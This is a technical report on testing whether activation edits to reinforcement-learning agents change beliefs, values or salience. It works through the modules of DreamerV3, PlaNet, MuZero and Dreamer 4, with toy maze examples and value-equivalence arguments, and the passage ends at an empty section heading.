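# Agents with separate world-model and reward modules as a test of whether an activation edit changed a belief or a value

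## Why it is hard to say what an activation edit changed

An activation edit changes numbers inside a neural network while the network is running. Its effect on behaviour can be easy to see, but what it changed inside the network is harder to tell. For example, editing a few numbers in a network that guides an agent through a maze may send the agent to a different corner. The network may now represent the maze wrongly, or it may represent the maze correctly but pursue something else in it, and the agent can take the same path in both cases. One proposal for telling these cases apart starts with agents that engineers built from separate parts, one to model the world and another to predict reward. A researcher who edits one of these parts should know whether the edit changed a belief or a value, and can use that knowledge to check tests intended for networks whose parts have no known roles.

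### Agents, policies and activations

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, which are numbers that measure how well it is doing at its task. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more total reward. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary. The environment has a state, which in a maze would include the position of every wall and object, and the state changes as the agent acts. The agent often gets only an observation, which is a partial view of the state. Its policy, π, assigns a probability to each available action, given the task and everything the agent has observed and done so far. In symbols, a_t ~ π(· | h_t, g), where a_t is the action at time t, h_t is the history of observations and actions, and g is the task.

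A world model represents the current state and predicts what follows from each action. It can supply the information that a left turn leads to a dead end, but it doesn't determine whether the agent turns left. Some agents have a world model as a distinct component. Others, called end-to-end policies, are single networks trained only to act well, with no part assigned to modelling anything. Zhu points out that acting well often requires a network to capture the relevant aspects of its environment implicitly. An end-to-end policy may therefore hold something like beliefs about the maze, but nobody has marked where in the network they are.

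A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units, which are set by training and stay fixed while the network runs. The activations are the values the units take for a particular input, and the network recomputes them at every step. An activation edit overwrites or adds to some of the activations without changing the weights. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) describes a widely used version, activation steering, in which the researcher adds a fixed direction to the activations, often one built by averaging activations recorded during some task or behaviour.

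Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says that a network's currently active attitudes are in its activations, while its standing attitudes, such as knowledge not currently in use, are in its weights. On this view, an activation edit changes what the network currently believes or aims at, but not its stored knowledge.

### Belief, value and salience edits

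Philosophers commonly distinguish beliefs from desires by saying that a belief should conform to the world, while a desire calls for the world to conform to it (*Propositional Attitudes*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Neither produces action alone. Chalmers links them with a rough rule that a system desires something when it acts in a way that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. The rule can apply to systems without minds, such as Chalmers's example of a thermostat, which represents one temperature and aims at another.

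In this report, a belief edit changes what the agent represents about the current state or the consequences of actions. A value edit changes how highly the agent rates an outcome. A salience edit changes how much of the agent's processing goes to something, without changing its beliefs or values.

All three definitions identify a state by its role in producing action, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several disciplines talk about representation, gives the example of judging the average direction of a field of moving dots. Many internal states may carry information about the direction, but only some of them contribute to the judgment. An edit to one of the other states is not a belief edit as defined here, however accurately a researcher can read the direction from that state.

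Take a maze with a gold coin in the north-east corner and a copper coin in the south-west. Suppose the agent treats gold as worth 10 and copper as worth 4, expects to reach whichever coin it sets out for nine times in ten, and scores each corner by the formula

score = attention × chance of getting the coin × worth of the coin

with attention at 1 for both corners. It walks north-east. After an edit it walks south-west, and any of three quite different edits would have that effect.

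| Edit | What changes inside the agent | North-east score | South-west score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| Belief | It represents the coins as having swapped corners | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Value | It treats copper as worth 20 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Salience | The north-east corner gets a fifth of the usual attention | 1.8 | 3.6 |

A real network may not compute anything this tidy. Even in the toy version, the salience row is the least certain, because the drop in attention could also be described as a drop in the value of gold from 10 to 2, and both descriptions give identical scores for this one choice. They can be distinguished only if attention can vary while value stays fixed. If both coins are directly in front of the agent, so that each gets full processing, an agent with a salience edit should go back to taking gold. If it never does so under any arrangement, there is no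 difference between the salience edit and a value edit.

### Why one walk does not settle the label

This ambiguity already appears in published work. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes moving a trained network's target by changing one activation. The paper uses the term "goal representations" for parts of the network that track where an object is.

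Researchers studying animal behaviour met the same difficulty much earlier. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, observed that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. Bennett's example is an animal that screams at an eagle. Perhaps it wanted to eat the eagle and thought the scream would make the bird drop dead. This explanation is absurd, but it fits the scream, because almost any desire can explain an action if we also attribute a suitable belief.

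Bennett finds two protections against swapping one combination of beliefs and desires for another in this way. First, researchers can tie an animal's beliefs to its surroundings, given some theory of what it is sensitive to. Second, they can rely on its desires staying fairly constant, apart from changes with a visible cause such as a recent meal, so they can check an attribution made today against behaviour tomorrow. An animal whose basic desires shifted rapidly with no outward sign would be unpredictable, and Bennett adds that evolution has left no such animals.

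An activation edit can create cases where one of Bennett's protections fails when the researcher needs it. The edit can break the link between what the agent represents and what is in front of it, or it can change what the agent pursues from one step to the next even though nothing in the maze indicates the change.

Watching the agent in more situations helps, as Bennett recommends, because a single episode can be interpreted only by guessing what would happen on other occasions. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine an agent's reward function. They split a policy π into a reward function R, which scores outcomes, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. For every policy and every reward function, some planner satisfies p(R) = π, because a planner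 can ignore the reward function and always output π. Even someone who knew what the agent would do in every possible situation could therefore not infer its values without assuming something about how it turns values into actions, and false beliefs can distort that step.

Examining the network's activations does not remove the problem either. Researchers commonly do this with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a variable from the activations. Training a probe requires examples where the variable's true value is known. These are easy to get for the position of a coin, but Chalmers notes that for goals it is not obvious how to proceed without independent information about what the goals are. Even a successful probe does not establish whether the network uses the information the probe reads. Similarly, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Represented but Not Used*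 that a poor decision does not reveal whether a model failed to represent the consequences of its actions or represented them but failed to use that information.

Shih and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting an edit as changing a state only when later computation uses the edited value as that state, because two interventions can lead to the same answer through different computations. In the maze, an edit that moves the gold coin on the agent's internal map should produce a suitable route from any starting point, including a detour if someone adds a wall. An edit that only pushes the output towards "go south" would fail to do this. It isn't a belief, value or salience edit, so a test that can choose only among those labels will always mislabel it.

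### Why the label matters

Evidence can correct a false belief. Suppose the agent in the belief row of the table arrives in the south-west and finds copper. If it updates its picture of the maze from what it sees, it goes back for the gold. The agent in the value row came for the copper. Nothing it could observe in the maze would show the change to be a mistake, since treating copper as worth 20 is not a claim about where things are or what causes what. Only a further intervention, such as removing the edit or retraining the network, would restore the old preference.

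This contrast is clear only if the researcher makes the edit once and then removes it. If the researcher reapplies the edit at every step, it may also override what the agent sees when it observes the copper coin, and a belief edit will then look as resistant to correction as a value edit.

For AI safety, it matters a great deal whether a system believes that a war has occurred or has war as a goal, to use Chalmers's example. An engineer who confuses beliefs with goals may also think an edit removed a dangerous goal when it only hid the object of that goal from the system. The behaviour could then return as soon as the system detected the object in a way the edit did not cover.

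### The proposal and what it assumes

The proposal begins with a modular agent, built and trained with separate parts for perception, dynamics (what leads to what) and reward. The usual example is Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a world model and train their behaviour inside it. A researcher edits one known part and labels the edit "belief" if it targets what the world model represents about the maze, or "value" if it targets the reward model, which predicts the immediate reward of a state. This labelling assumes that each part does the job it is named for and no other, and that the agent's actions still depend on that part when the edit takes place. A reward model's predictions can also be false, which makes it look rather like a store of beliefs about reward. Calling an edit to it a value edit is fair only if the agent uses those predictions to rank outcomes.

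Next, the researcher hides the labels and develops tests that recover them from behaviour or activations, without using the map of the agent's parts. This assumes that belief, value and salience edits have different effects, and that the tests detect those differences. But if every value edit in the experiment happened to be larger than every belief edit, a test that measured only size would recover every label and be useless anywhere else. Salience edits are also harder to make, because an agent built from perception, dynamics and reward has no obvious salience part, so the researcher would have to find or build one.

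The last step applies the tests to an end-to-end policy and uses the results to label each edit as a change to a belief or a value. This assumes that a network without modules has something corresponding to the division between beliefs and values, and that edits to it produce the same test results as in the modular agent. Neither assumption is safe, because a network that wasn't built around that division may mix the two, or may have learned direct links from observations to actions with little of either in between. The correct labels for edits to such a network are also unknown, so there is nothing to check the results against.

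No published study appears to carry out all three steps. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) comes close to the editing step. It describes a model that predicts an agent's goal from its path, with separate internal channels for the agent's desires and beliefs. The experimenters hold the observed path fixed, edit one channel and recompute the predicted goal. They acknowledge that this isolates how the predictor responds to an edit and does not show that the edit's effect matches what a real agent would do. The proposal requires editing the acting agent itself.

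### What a ground-truth label is

A ground-truth label is one that researchers know from how they built and edited the agent, without inferring it from the agent's later behavior. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, already check their methods on networks whose ground truth is known. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to produce such networks. Researchers can compile a simple program into a network's weights, so that the network implements exactly that program, or they can train an ordinary network to work the way a chosen explanation describes.

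Shih and colleagues get their ground truth from the task instead. Their language models track a state that changes with each move in a sequence, according to a rule the researchers know. When the researchers flip a hidden part of that state inside the network, they can use the rule to work out what the next state must be if the network is computing from the flipped value. They can then repeat the test with a different next move.

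A researcher who edits the world-model module of a modular agent knows for certain which module received the edit. Calling the edit a change of belief also assumes that the module holds only beliefs. The researcher infers this from the agent's design, but training may have given the module other functions as well.

A researcher might check a test against 50 edits to a world model, all labelled "belief", and 50 edits to a reward model, all labelled "value". Suppose the world model has picked up information about reward during training, so that 20 of the "belief" edits also change how much the agent values the gold coin. If those 20 edits had nothing else in common, a sound test would disagree with the labels in scattered cases, and the researcher would have a reason to investigate. But the 20 edits are likely to share a pattern. For example, they might be exactly the edits that change the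 representation of the coin. A researcher who tunes the test to match the labels will then tune it to classify that pattern as "belief", and the test will score 100 out of 100. When the same pattern occurs in an end-to-end policy, the test will classify a change of goal as a change of belief, and anyone who relies on that classification will wait for evidence to correct the agent.

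## How the modules are connected and what an edit to each one does

Labelling an edit by the module it changes works only if the agent's actions depend on that module at the time. In DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, this condition fails for the reward predictor, the module that matters most to the proposal. DreamerV3 relies on the predictor during training, but the trained agent chooses its actions without it.

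### DreamerV3's world model

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent made of three neural networks that learn at the same time. A world model predicts the outcomes of actions, a critic estimates how much reward will follow from each outcome, and an actor picks the actions. Using the same settings for every task, the agent learned more than 150 tasks, including collecting diamonds in Minecraft.

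The world model has six parts. At each time step t it receives an observation x_t, such as an image of the maze from where the agent stands, and computes the following:

- Sequence model: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})
- Encoder: z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)
- Dynamics predictor: ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)
- Reward predictor: r̂_t ~ p(r̂_t | h_t, z_t)
- Continue predictor: ĉ_t ~ p(ĉ_t | h_t, z_t)
- Decoder: x̂_t ~ p(x̂_t | h_t, z_t)

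The symbol ~ means that the value on the left is a random draw from the distribution on the right, and a hat marks a prediction. Here h_t is a memory vector, although it stood for the full history in the formula for a policy.

The sequence model updates this memory from the previous memory, the previous codes and the last action. If the agent saw the gold coin and then turned away, only the memory can still hold the coin's position. The encoder combines the memory with the current image to produce z_t, a set of discrete codes. The memory h_t and the codes z_t together make up the model state, s_t. The dynamics predictor predicts the codes from the memory alone, so the world model can continue a trajectory without an image. The last three parts use the model state to predict the current reward, whether the episode continues, and the image itself.

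The encoder and the dynamics predictor both output probabilities, from which the agent samples the codes. Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into these probabilities so that no code is certain. An edit made before sampling therefore changes only the odds of each code. A researcher comparing an edited run with an unedited one should use the same random numbers in both.

Training fits all six parts jointly. The recorded rewards are among the targets, so information about reward can end up in the model state as well as in the reward predictor.

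### How the actor and critic learn

The actor assigns probabilities to actions given the model state, a_t ~ π(a_t | s_t). The critic estimates the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …, with γ = 0.997

A gold coin worth 10 that is 100 steps away adds about 7.4 to the return.

Both networks learn from imagined trajectories. Training starts from a model state taken from recorded experience. The actor picks an action, the sequence model updates the memory, the dynamics predictor supplies the next codes and the reward predictor supplies a reward. This continues to a horizon of 16 steps without any contact with the real maze. The agent then works out a return for each step, starting from the last one:

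R^λ_t = r_t + γ c_t [(1 − λ) v_t + λ R^λ_{t+1}], ending with R^λ_T = v_T

Here v_t is the critic's estimate, c_t is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, and λ sets how much weight goes to the critic's estimate versus later rewards. Training makes an imagined action more likely in proportion to (R^λ_t − v_t) / max(1, S), which is positive when the return is higher than the critic's estimate. S measures the spread of returns from the 5th to the 95th percentile. A small extra term encourages the actor to explore.

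Suppose a researcher edits the reward predictor so that it predicts a reward of 20 for copper instead of 4, and keeps the edit in place while imagination training resumes. Imagined trajectories that reach the copper coin within the horizon now earn higher returns, so the actor learns to repeat the actions that led there. The change takes longer for starting points further away, because rewards beyond the horizon affect the actor only through the critic, which first has to learn copper's new value.

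Some details of the training recipe would undo or weaken the edit. If the world model keeps learning, its reward predictor will learn to cancel the edit, because its targets are still the recorded rewards. The researcher can prevent this by freezing the world model. DreamerV2 already holds its world model fixed while the actor and critic learn (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*). DreamerV3's critic also trains on recorded trajectories with their real rewards, at a weight of 0.3 against 1 for imagined ones. It would therefore keep training on copper's old reward of 4 unless the researcher switched this off or rewrote the records. An edit that doubled every predicted reward would have very little effect, because S would also double wherever it was already above 1. To change what the retrained agent pursues, the edit has to change the worth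 of some outcomes relative to others.

### What runs when the agent acts

Once training is over, Hafner and colleagues select actions by sampling from the actor "without lookahead". The whole computation for one step is:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), then z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t), then a_t ~ π(a_t | h_t, z_t)

The predicted reward r̂_t does not appear in any of these three expressions. So if a researcher makes the reward predictor output 20 for copper, the probability of every action stays the same, and the agent still walks to the gold. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, describe agents of this type as using the world model and value function only during training, which leaves a purely reactive policy. In DreamerV3, however, the encoder and sequence model are part of the world model and keep running after training.

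The dynamics predictor does not keep running in the deployed agent, or at least nothing there uses its output, even though "what leads to what" sounds like a belief that should guide action. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) edits DreamerV3 at the dynamics predictor, leaves the memory unchanged, and measures the effect on the imagined steps that follow. The edit can affect those steps because imagined codes feed into the next memory. When the agent acts in a real maze, the codes come from the encoder instead, so the same edit would change no action.

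An edit to the model state s_t takes effect on the same step because the actor reads s_t. If the edited state represents the coins as having swapped corners, and the actor responds as it would to a real swap, the agent turns south-west on that step. The edited codes also enter the next memory, so the effect can outlast the edit.

A test that looks only at the deployed agent's paths could therefore tell model-state edits from reward-predictor edits only by checking whether anything changed, much like the earlier test that measured only an edit's size. This check would be useless on an end-to-end policy, where researchers usually take interest in an edit because it changed behaviour.

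Calling an edit to the reward predictor a value edit is also a problem, because a value edit has to change something that helps produce action, and the reward predictor in a deployed DreamerV3 does not. Imagination training put the preference for gold that shows in the agent's path into the actor's weights, mixed with everything else the actor learned about getting around mazes. In this respect the actor is a small end-to-end policy that takes the model state as its input.

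Retraining the actor turns a reward edit into a real change of preference. But that change is in the actor's weights, and the tests are meant for edits that leave all weights unchanged. A test that detects retrained actors may be picking up signs of retraining rather than the change of preference.

### Agents that plan before each action

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes background planning, which uses a model to update a policy, from decision-time planning, which uses the model to select the current action. Dreamer uses background planning. An agent that plans at decision time uses its reward predictions every time it acts, so an edit to them can take effect on the next step.

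The simplest example is PlaNet, an earlier agent from *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018). Its world model has the same basic design as DreamerV3's, with a memory, a random component, a reward model and a decoder, but PlaNet has no actor or critic. Instead, it plans at every step, without using the decoder. It samples 1,000 sequences of 12 actions, runs each through the world model, adds up the predicted rewards and samples again around the best 100. After ten rounds of this, it carries out only the first action of the resulting plan.

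If a researcher raises the reward for copper in PlaNet, the plans that reach copper get higher totals immediately, and the agent can turn around on its next step without retraining. However high its predicted reward, a copper coin beyond the planning horizon adds nothing to any plan's total. The horizon is 12 actions, and PlaNet repeats each action two to eight times depending on the task, so a plan covers 24 to 96 steps of the environment.

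MuZero is more complicated. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to predict rewards, values and good actions, and it uses all three in a tree search before each move. The search consists of many simulations, each of which follows a path of imagined actions and ends by asking a value network what the last state is worth. The estimated return of a path that is l steps long is

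G = r_1 + γ r_2 + … + γ^{l−1} r_l + γ^l v_l

An edit to the predicted rewards changes the r terms but not v_l, which the network learned under the old rewards. The agent therefore counts a copper coin inside the search tree at its new worth and a coin beyond the tree at its old worth.

MuZero's policy network also affects which actions the search tries at all. At each point the search picks the action with the highest value of

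Q(s,a) + P(s,a) × √N / (1 + N(s,a)) × c

where Q is the average return found so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, P is the probability that the policy network gives the action, N counts all visits to the state, N(s,a) counts visits to that action, and c is close to 1.25. Suppose the policy network, trained when gold was worth more, gives "north" a probability of 0.95 and "south" 0.05, and that Q for north stays at 0.5. Actions that the search has not tried start with a Q of 0. After 49 visits, all of them to north, the scores are about 0.67 for north and 0.44 for south, so the search still hasn't tried going south. It does so only after roughly 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 50 simulations per search in Atari games and 800 in board games. With 50, the copper coin could be worth any amount and the search would never find out.

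It is unclear how often this would happen in trained agents. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari games well even with one simulation, which amounts to following the policy network alone. Hamrick and colleagues likewise concluded that planning helps MuZero most during learning. But in *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, and found that the agents did substantially better with search than with the policy network alone. None of these studies edited the agents' rewards, so the policy network and the search favored actions based on the same reward. After an edit, the search would use the new reward while the policy network would still reflect the old one. If an agent plays well with little search, the edit might therefore not show in its behavior.

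He and colleagues also found that MuZero's model becomes less accurate the further a policy departs from the behaviour that produced the model's training data. A successful reward edit pushes the agent towards such unfamiliar behaviour. The agent may then walk into a wall on the way to the copper because the model predicts badly there, and an observer could mistake the value edit for a belief edit.

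Another disadvantage of MuZero as a source of labels is that it has no decoder, so a researcher who edits its hidden state cannot decode it to see whether the coins have moved. Schrittwieser and colleagues also do not require the hidden state to match the true state of the environment. The same network, the dynamics function, outputs both the reward and the next hidden state, so an edit inside it may change both.

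Spieler and Behnke keep Dreamer's modules and add planning at each step. Their planner rolls out a few action sequences from the actor, then adjusts each one in the direction that raises its predicted return. With the planner, Dreamer's average score over three training runs rose from 182 to 298 on a simulated hopping task and from 751 to 836 on a running task, so the predictions do influence what the agent does. But the influence is local. In the main version, the planner starts from five sequences, predicts three steps ahead and makes one adjustment, and a learned value function estimates the return after that. A reward edit might therefore change how the agent grasps a nearby coin without sending it to the other corner.

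With such an agent, the researcher could check a reward edit by applying it twice, first with the planner off and then with it on. The edit should have no effect while the planner is off. If it does, it has changed more than the reward predictor.

### Edit sites and their labels

The table shows what an edit to each part of DreamerV3 should do. The last column is for a version with an added planner that uses the critic's estimates for the end of each plan.

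| Edit site | Label | Outputs that should change | When the deployed agent's actions change | With a planner added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output (z_t) | Belief about the current state | Decoded image, predicted reward, critic's estimate, action, next memory | Same step | Same step |
| Recurrent memory (h_t) | Belief about the current state, including things out of sight | All of the above, and the predicted codes | Same step, and later steps while the memory lasts | Same step |
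| Dynamics predictor (ẑ_t) | Belief about consequences | Imagined states, and the images and rewards predicted from them | After the actor retrains in imagination | Next decision |
| Reward predictor (r̂_t) | Value, once actions depend on it | Predicted reward and imagined returns | After the actor retrains in imagination | Next decision, within the planning horizon |
| Critic (v_t) | Neither | Estimated return | After the actor retrains in imagination | Next decision |
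| Actor (π) | Neither | Action probabilities | Same step | Next decision, in part |

Unedited world models sometimes make the mistake described in the encoder row. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes how a model given an unfamiliar maze might reconstruct it with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from its training data. Every later prediction is then based on the wrong walls. A belief edit to the encoder's output should likewise affect every part that reads the model state.

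An edit to the critic can't be cleanly labelled as a change to a belief or a value, because the critic's output combines the two. In the earlier maze, the north-east corner scored 9.0, for a nine-in-ten chance of a coin worth 10. Suppose an edit lowers the critic's estimate for that corner to 3.6. That estimate would be correct if the coin were now worth 4, or if it were still worth 10 but the agent had only a 36% chance of reaching it. We can't tell which from the estimate alone, and the critic was never trained to keep the two apart.

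An edit to the actor's output is the "go south" edit discussed earlier, so it counts as neither a belief edit nor a value edit. Edits deeper inside the actor are harder to classify. The actor has three layers, and some of its internal activations may well represent something like "gold is the target". If they do, the researcher has to find this out with the same methods they would use on an end-to-end policy, because nothing inside the actor is labelled by design.

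No row of the table corresponds to salience. A researcher could probably come closest by building a gate between the model state and the actor. The gate would multiply whatever signal represents the north-east coin by 0.2, while the decoder and the reward predictor still received the full signal. The action would then change while the decoded image and the predicted reward stayed the same, as they should for a salience edit. But the actor may react to a weak coin signal as if the coin were absent. In that case, the gate would have changed the only copy of the belief that guides action.

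### One vector, several readers

Even the encoder and memory rows are too simple, because the decoder, reward predictor, critic and actor all take the same model state as input. An edit to that state may change one module's output without changing the others'.

Consider a model state with three numbers, (s₁, s₂, s₃), and three simple readers:

- Decoded position of the gold coin = s₁ + s₂
- Predicted reward = s₂ + s₃
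- Pull towards the north-east = s₁ + s₃

The third stands for the actor. The higher the pull, the more likely the agent is to walk north-east. Here is what four edits do:

| Amount added to (s₁, s₂, s₃) | Decoded position | Predicted reward | Pull towards the north-east |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 | +2 |

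All four edits are to the model state, so labelling them by module would make them all "belief" edits. Adding 1 to s₁ fits that label, because it changes the decoded observation and the action but not the predicted reward. Adding 1 to s₃ looks like a value edit, because it changes the predicted reward but not the decoded observation, yet it has exactly the same effect on the agent's path as adding 1 to s₁. Adding 1 to s₂ changes both the decoded observation and the predicted reward but no action. The edit in the last row has the largest effect on behaviour, but it changes neither the decoded observation nor the predicted reward.

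A probe trained to read the coin's position would find the direction (1, 1, 0). Pushing the model state along that direction moves the coin by 2 but also raises the predicted reward by 1. The smallest edit that moves the coin by exactly 1 and leaves the predicted reward unchanged is (2/3, 1/3, −1/3), which raises the pull by only 1/3. The edit (1, 0, 0) has the same effect on the coin and the predicted reward but raises the pull by 1. Two edits can therefore change the decoder's output and the predicted reward identically but differ threefold in their effect on the agent. A real model state has far more than three dimensions, and the modules that read it are not linear, which leaves much more room for such differences.

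A successful belief edit can change predicted reward. If the edited state represents the agent as standing on the gold coin, predicted reward should rise, because the value of gold has not changed and the agent now appears to have reached it. A researcher can check the edit by putting the agent on a real gold coin, recording the model state, and comparing it with the edited one. If predicted reward is higher in the edited state, the edit has added something besides the coin's position. A better method is to copy the recorded activations into the agent instead of constructing an edit by hand, much as Yao and colleagues do in one of their comparisons, although this leaves open what else those activations contain.

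### Dreamer 4's one-way mask

Dreamer 4 replaces part of this shared arrangement with a fixed barrier. Its world model, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), is a transformer, a network that divides its input into tokens and lets each token draw information from others through attention. Some tokens carry the image and others the actions. Once the world model has learned to predict video, the researchers add agent tokens, which receive a description of the current task. The policy and the reward model both take their inputs from these tokens.

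An attention mask lets agent tokens attend to every token but stops other tokens from attending to them. The mask is there so that the task can influence the predicted future only through the agent's actions. Without it, the world model might learn to predict, regardless of those actions, that the agent will soon hold the gold coin because the task is to fetch gold.

Dreamer 4 gives a guarantee about the labels that DreamerV3 lacks. In the three-number example, any number could feed any reader. In Dreamer 4, an edit to an agent token cannot change the predicted video for a given sequence of actions, because no connection runs from the agent tokens to the video prediction. If the prediction does change, the researcher has made a mistake.

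The mask also allows an edit to the goal that takes effect immediately. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on 20 Minecraft tasks and, during evaluation, guide it towards diamonds by giving it a series of tasks. A researcher could replace the internal signal for one task with the signal for another, and the policy should start pursuing the second task without retraining, while the world model's predictions for each action stay the same. This comes closer to a value edit in a running agent than anything DreamerV3 offers. Editing the reward model's output would still not change the agent's actions, because Dreamer 4, like DreamerV3, acts through its policy.

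The guarantee holds in only one direction. Agent tokens attend to the image tokens, so an edit to an image token can change the predicted video, the predicted reward and the action together, as in DreamerV3. The mask also doesn't stop the reward model's errors from adjusting the weights of the underlying transformer during training. Hansen and Wang explicitly say this happens in their smaller model, which largely follows Dreamer 4's design. The image tokens may therefore come to carry information about reward even though they cannot attend to the task.

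The agent tokens can also encode beliefs. They draw on the image tokens, so they may contain a separate copy of the gold coin's location, and the policy may rely on that copy. If it does, a researcher who alters the copy will send the agent to the wrong corner while the predicted video still shows the coin in its true place. This is a belief edit, judged by its role in producing the action, but anyone labelling it from a diagram of how the modules are connected would call it a value edit.

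## How far training mixes reward into the world model

During training, errors in predicting reward help shape Dreamer's model state, along with errors in predicting images. The model state may therefore hold more than beliefs, so an edit to it isn't necessarily a belief edit. Researchers can remove the influence of reward errors in Dreamer, usually without lowering its scores much, but not in MuZero, whose model learns only from rewards, values and choices of action.

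### Stopping the reward signal in Dreamer

Training reduces a neural network's error by adjusting its weights using a gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would change the error. Suppose DreamerV3 predicts too little reward for touching the gold coin. The gradient of that error passes back through the reward predictor into the encoder and the sequence model, which produce the model state it uses as input, so training adjusts all three. A researcher can stop the gradient at the model state. The reward predictor then still learns to predict reward from the model state, but its errors no longer change what the model state contains.

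Hafner and colleagues tested which training signals DreamerV3's representation depends on. On 14 tasks, they compared the full agent with a version that stopped the gradients of reward and value prediction, and with another that stopped the gradients of observation reconstruction. They concluded that performance depends mostly on reconstruction. The preprint of the same work, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), reports that the reward and value gradients further improved performance on some of the tasks.

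Hafner and colleagues ran a similar comparison for DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games and published the counts. The last column gives the agent's score as a share of the human world record, capped at 1 for each game and averaged over all 55.

| Gradient stopped | Games with a higher score | Games with a lower score | Ties (within 5%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.25 |
| Reward | 15 | 22 | 18 | 0.24 |
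| Image | 3 | 51 | 1 | 0.01 |

Another of their averages looks less reassuring. The uncapped mean score, measured relative to a professional player, fell from 11.33 to 6.18 when they stopped the reward gradients, though they warn that a few games dominate this average.

DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 differ in which gradients reach the world model. In DreamerV2, reward gradients reach it, but actor and critic gradients do not. The DreamerV3 experiment also had to stop value gradients, which implies that they normally reach the world model. The paper's world-model loss has no value term, so value gradients presumably enter when the critic trains on recorded trajectories. Anyone building a test agent would need to check this in the code.

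Stopping both kinds of gradient lowers the score slightly, but these experiments didn't measure what the model state contained, so they don't show how much cleaner the test agent would be. If the score hardly changes, the reward gradients may have added little to the model state, or they may have added a lot that the agent didn't need. One test would be to look for pairs of model states that decode to the same image but give different predicted rewards. If such pairs are common in the ordinary agent and rare in the one trained without these gradients, the reward gradients have added something that reconstruction didn't require.

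Reward can also affect the world model through the data the actor collects, even when reward gradients are stopped. An actor that seeks gold in the north-east corner spends its time on the way there, so the world model gets plenty of training on that corner and little on the south-west, and its beliefs about the north-east become more accurate.

### Right about values, wrong about the world

A model can also support good decisions while misrepresenting what happens. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) makes this precise. Let r(s,a) be the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and p(s′|s,a) the probability that state s′ follows. The value of a policy π in state s, written v_π(s), is the expected return (the discounted sum of future rewards) from following π starting in s.

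A learned model has its own reward function r̃ and its own transition probabilities p̃, which together give its own values ṽ_π. The model is properly value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π, if

ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every state s and every policy π in Π

Grimm and colleagues prove that this condition is enough for planning, even if r̃ differs from r or p̃ differs from p. If the values match for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), then the best policy in the model is also the best policy in the environment.

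An example with two states shows how this can go wrong for labels. An agent is in a place where a coin is either present or gone. It can grab or wait, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Waiting gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged, and no more reward is available once the coin is gone.

| | Reward for a grab | Chance that a grab removes the coin | Value of always grabbing |
|---|---|---|---|
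| Real environment | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Learned model | 0.55 | 50% | 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 |
| Model after correcting the transition | 0.55 | 100% | 0.55 |
| Model after correcting the reward | 1 | 50% | 1 / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.82 |

The learned model is wrong about the reward and wrong about what a grab does, but the errors cancel. Always waiting is worth 0 in both the model and the environment, so the model has the right value for both deterministic policies and recommends grabbing, as it should. (For a policy that grabs half the time, the values do differ: 0.91 in the environment and 0.85 in the model.)

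Suppose a researcher edits the transition so that a grab always removes the coin. The edit makes the model more accurate, and it counts as a belief edit because it is made in the world model. Yet it nearly halves the value of the coin. If another option nearby were worth 0.7, the agent would leave the coin for it, just as it would after a value edit. The label is misleading here because training fixed only the value that the transition and the reward produce together, not either one separately.

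Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on its error in proper value equivalence. MuZero also trains on the actual reward at each step, which would push the 0.55 back towards 1 and so discourage this particular cancellation. But training on reward does not constrain features that have no effect on value, and Grimm and colleagues prove that a value-equivalent model may give such features any dynamics. If a lamp blinks in the maze and no reward depends on it, the model can represent the lamp as always on, or leave it out. A researcher who wanted to edit the agent's belief about the lamp might find nothing to edit, because the rewards determined which facts the model needed.

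### What MuZero's model learns

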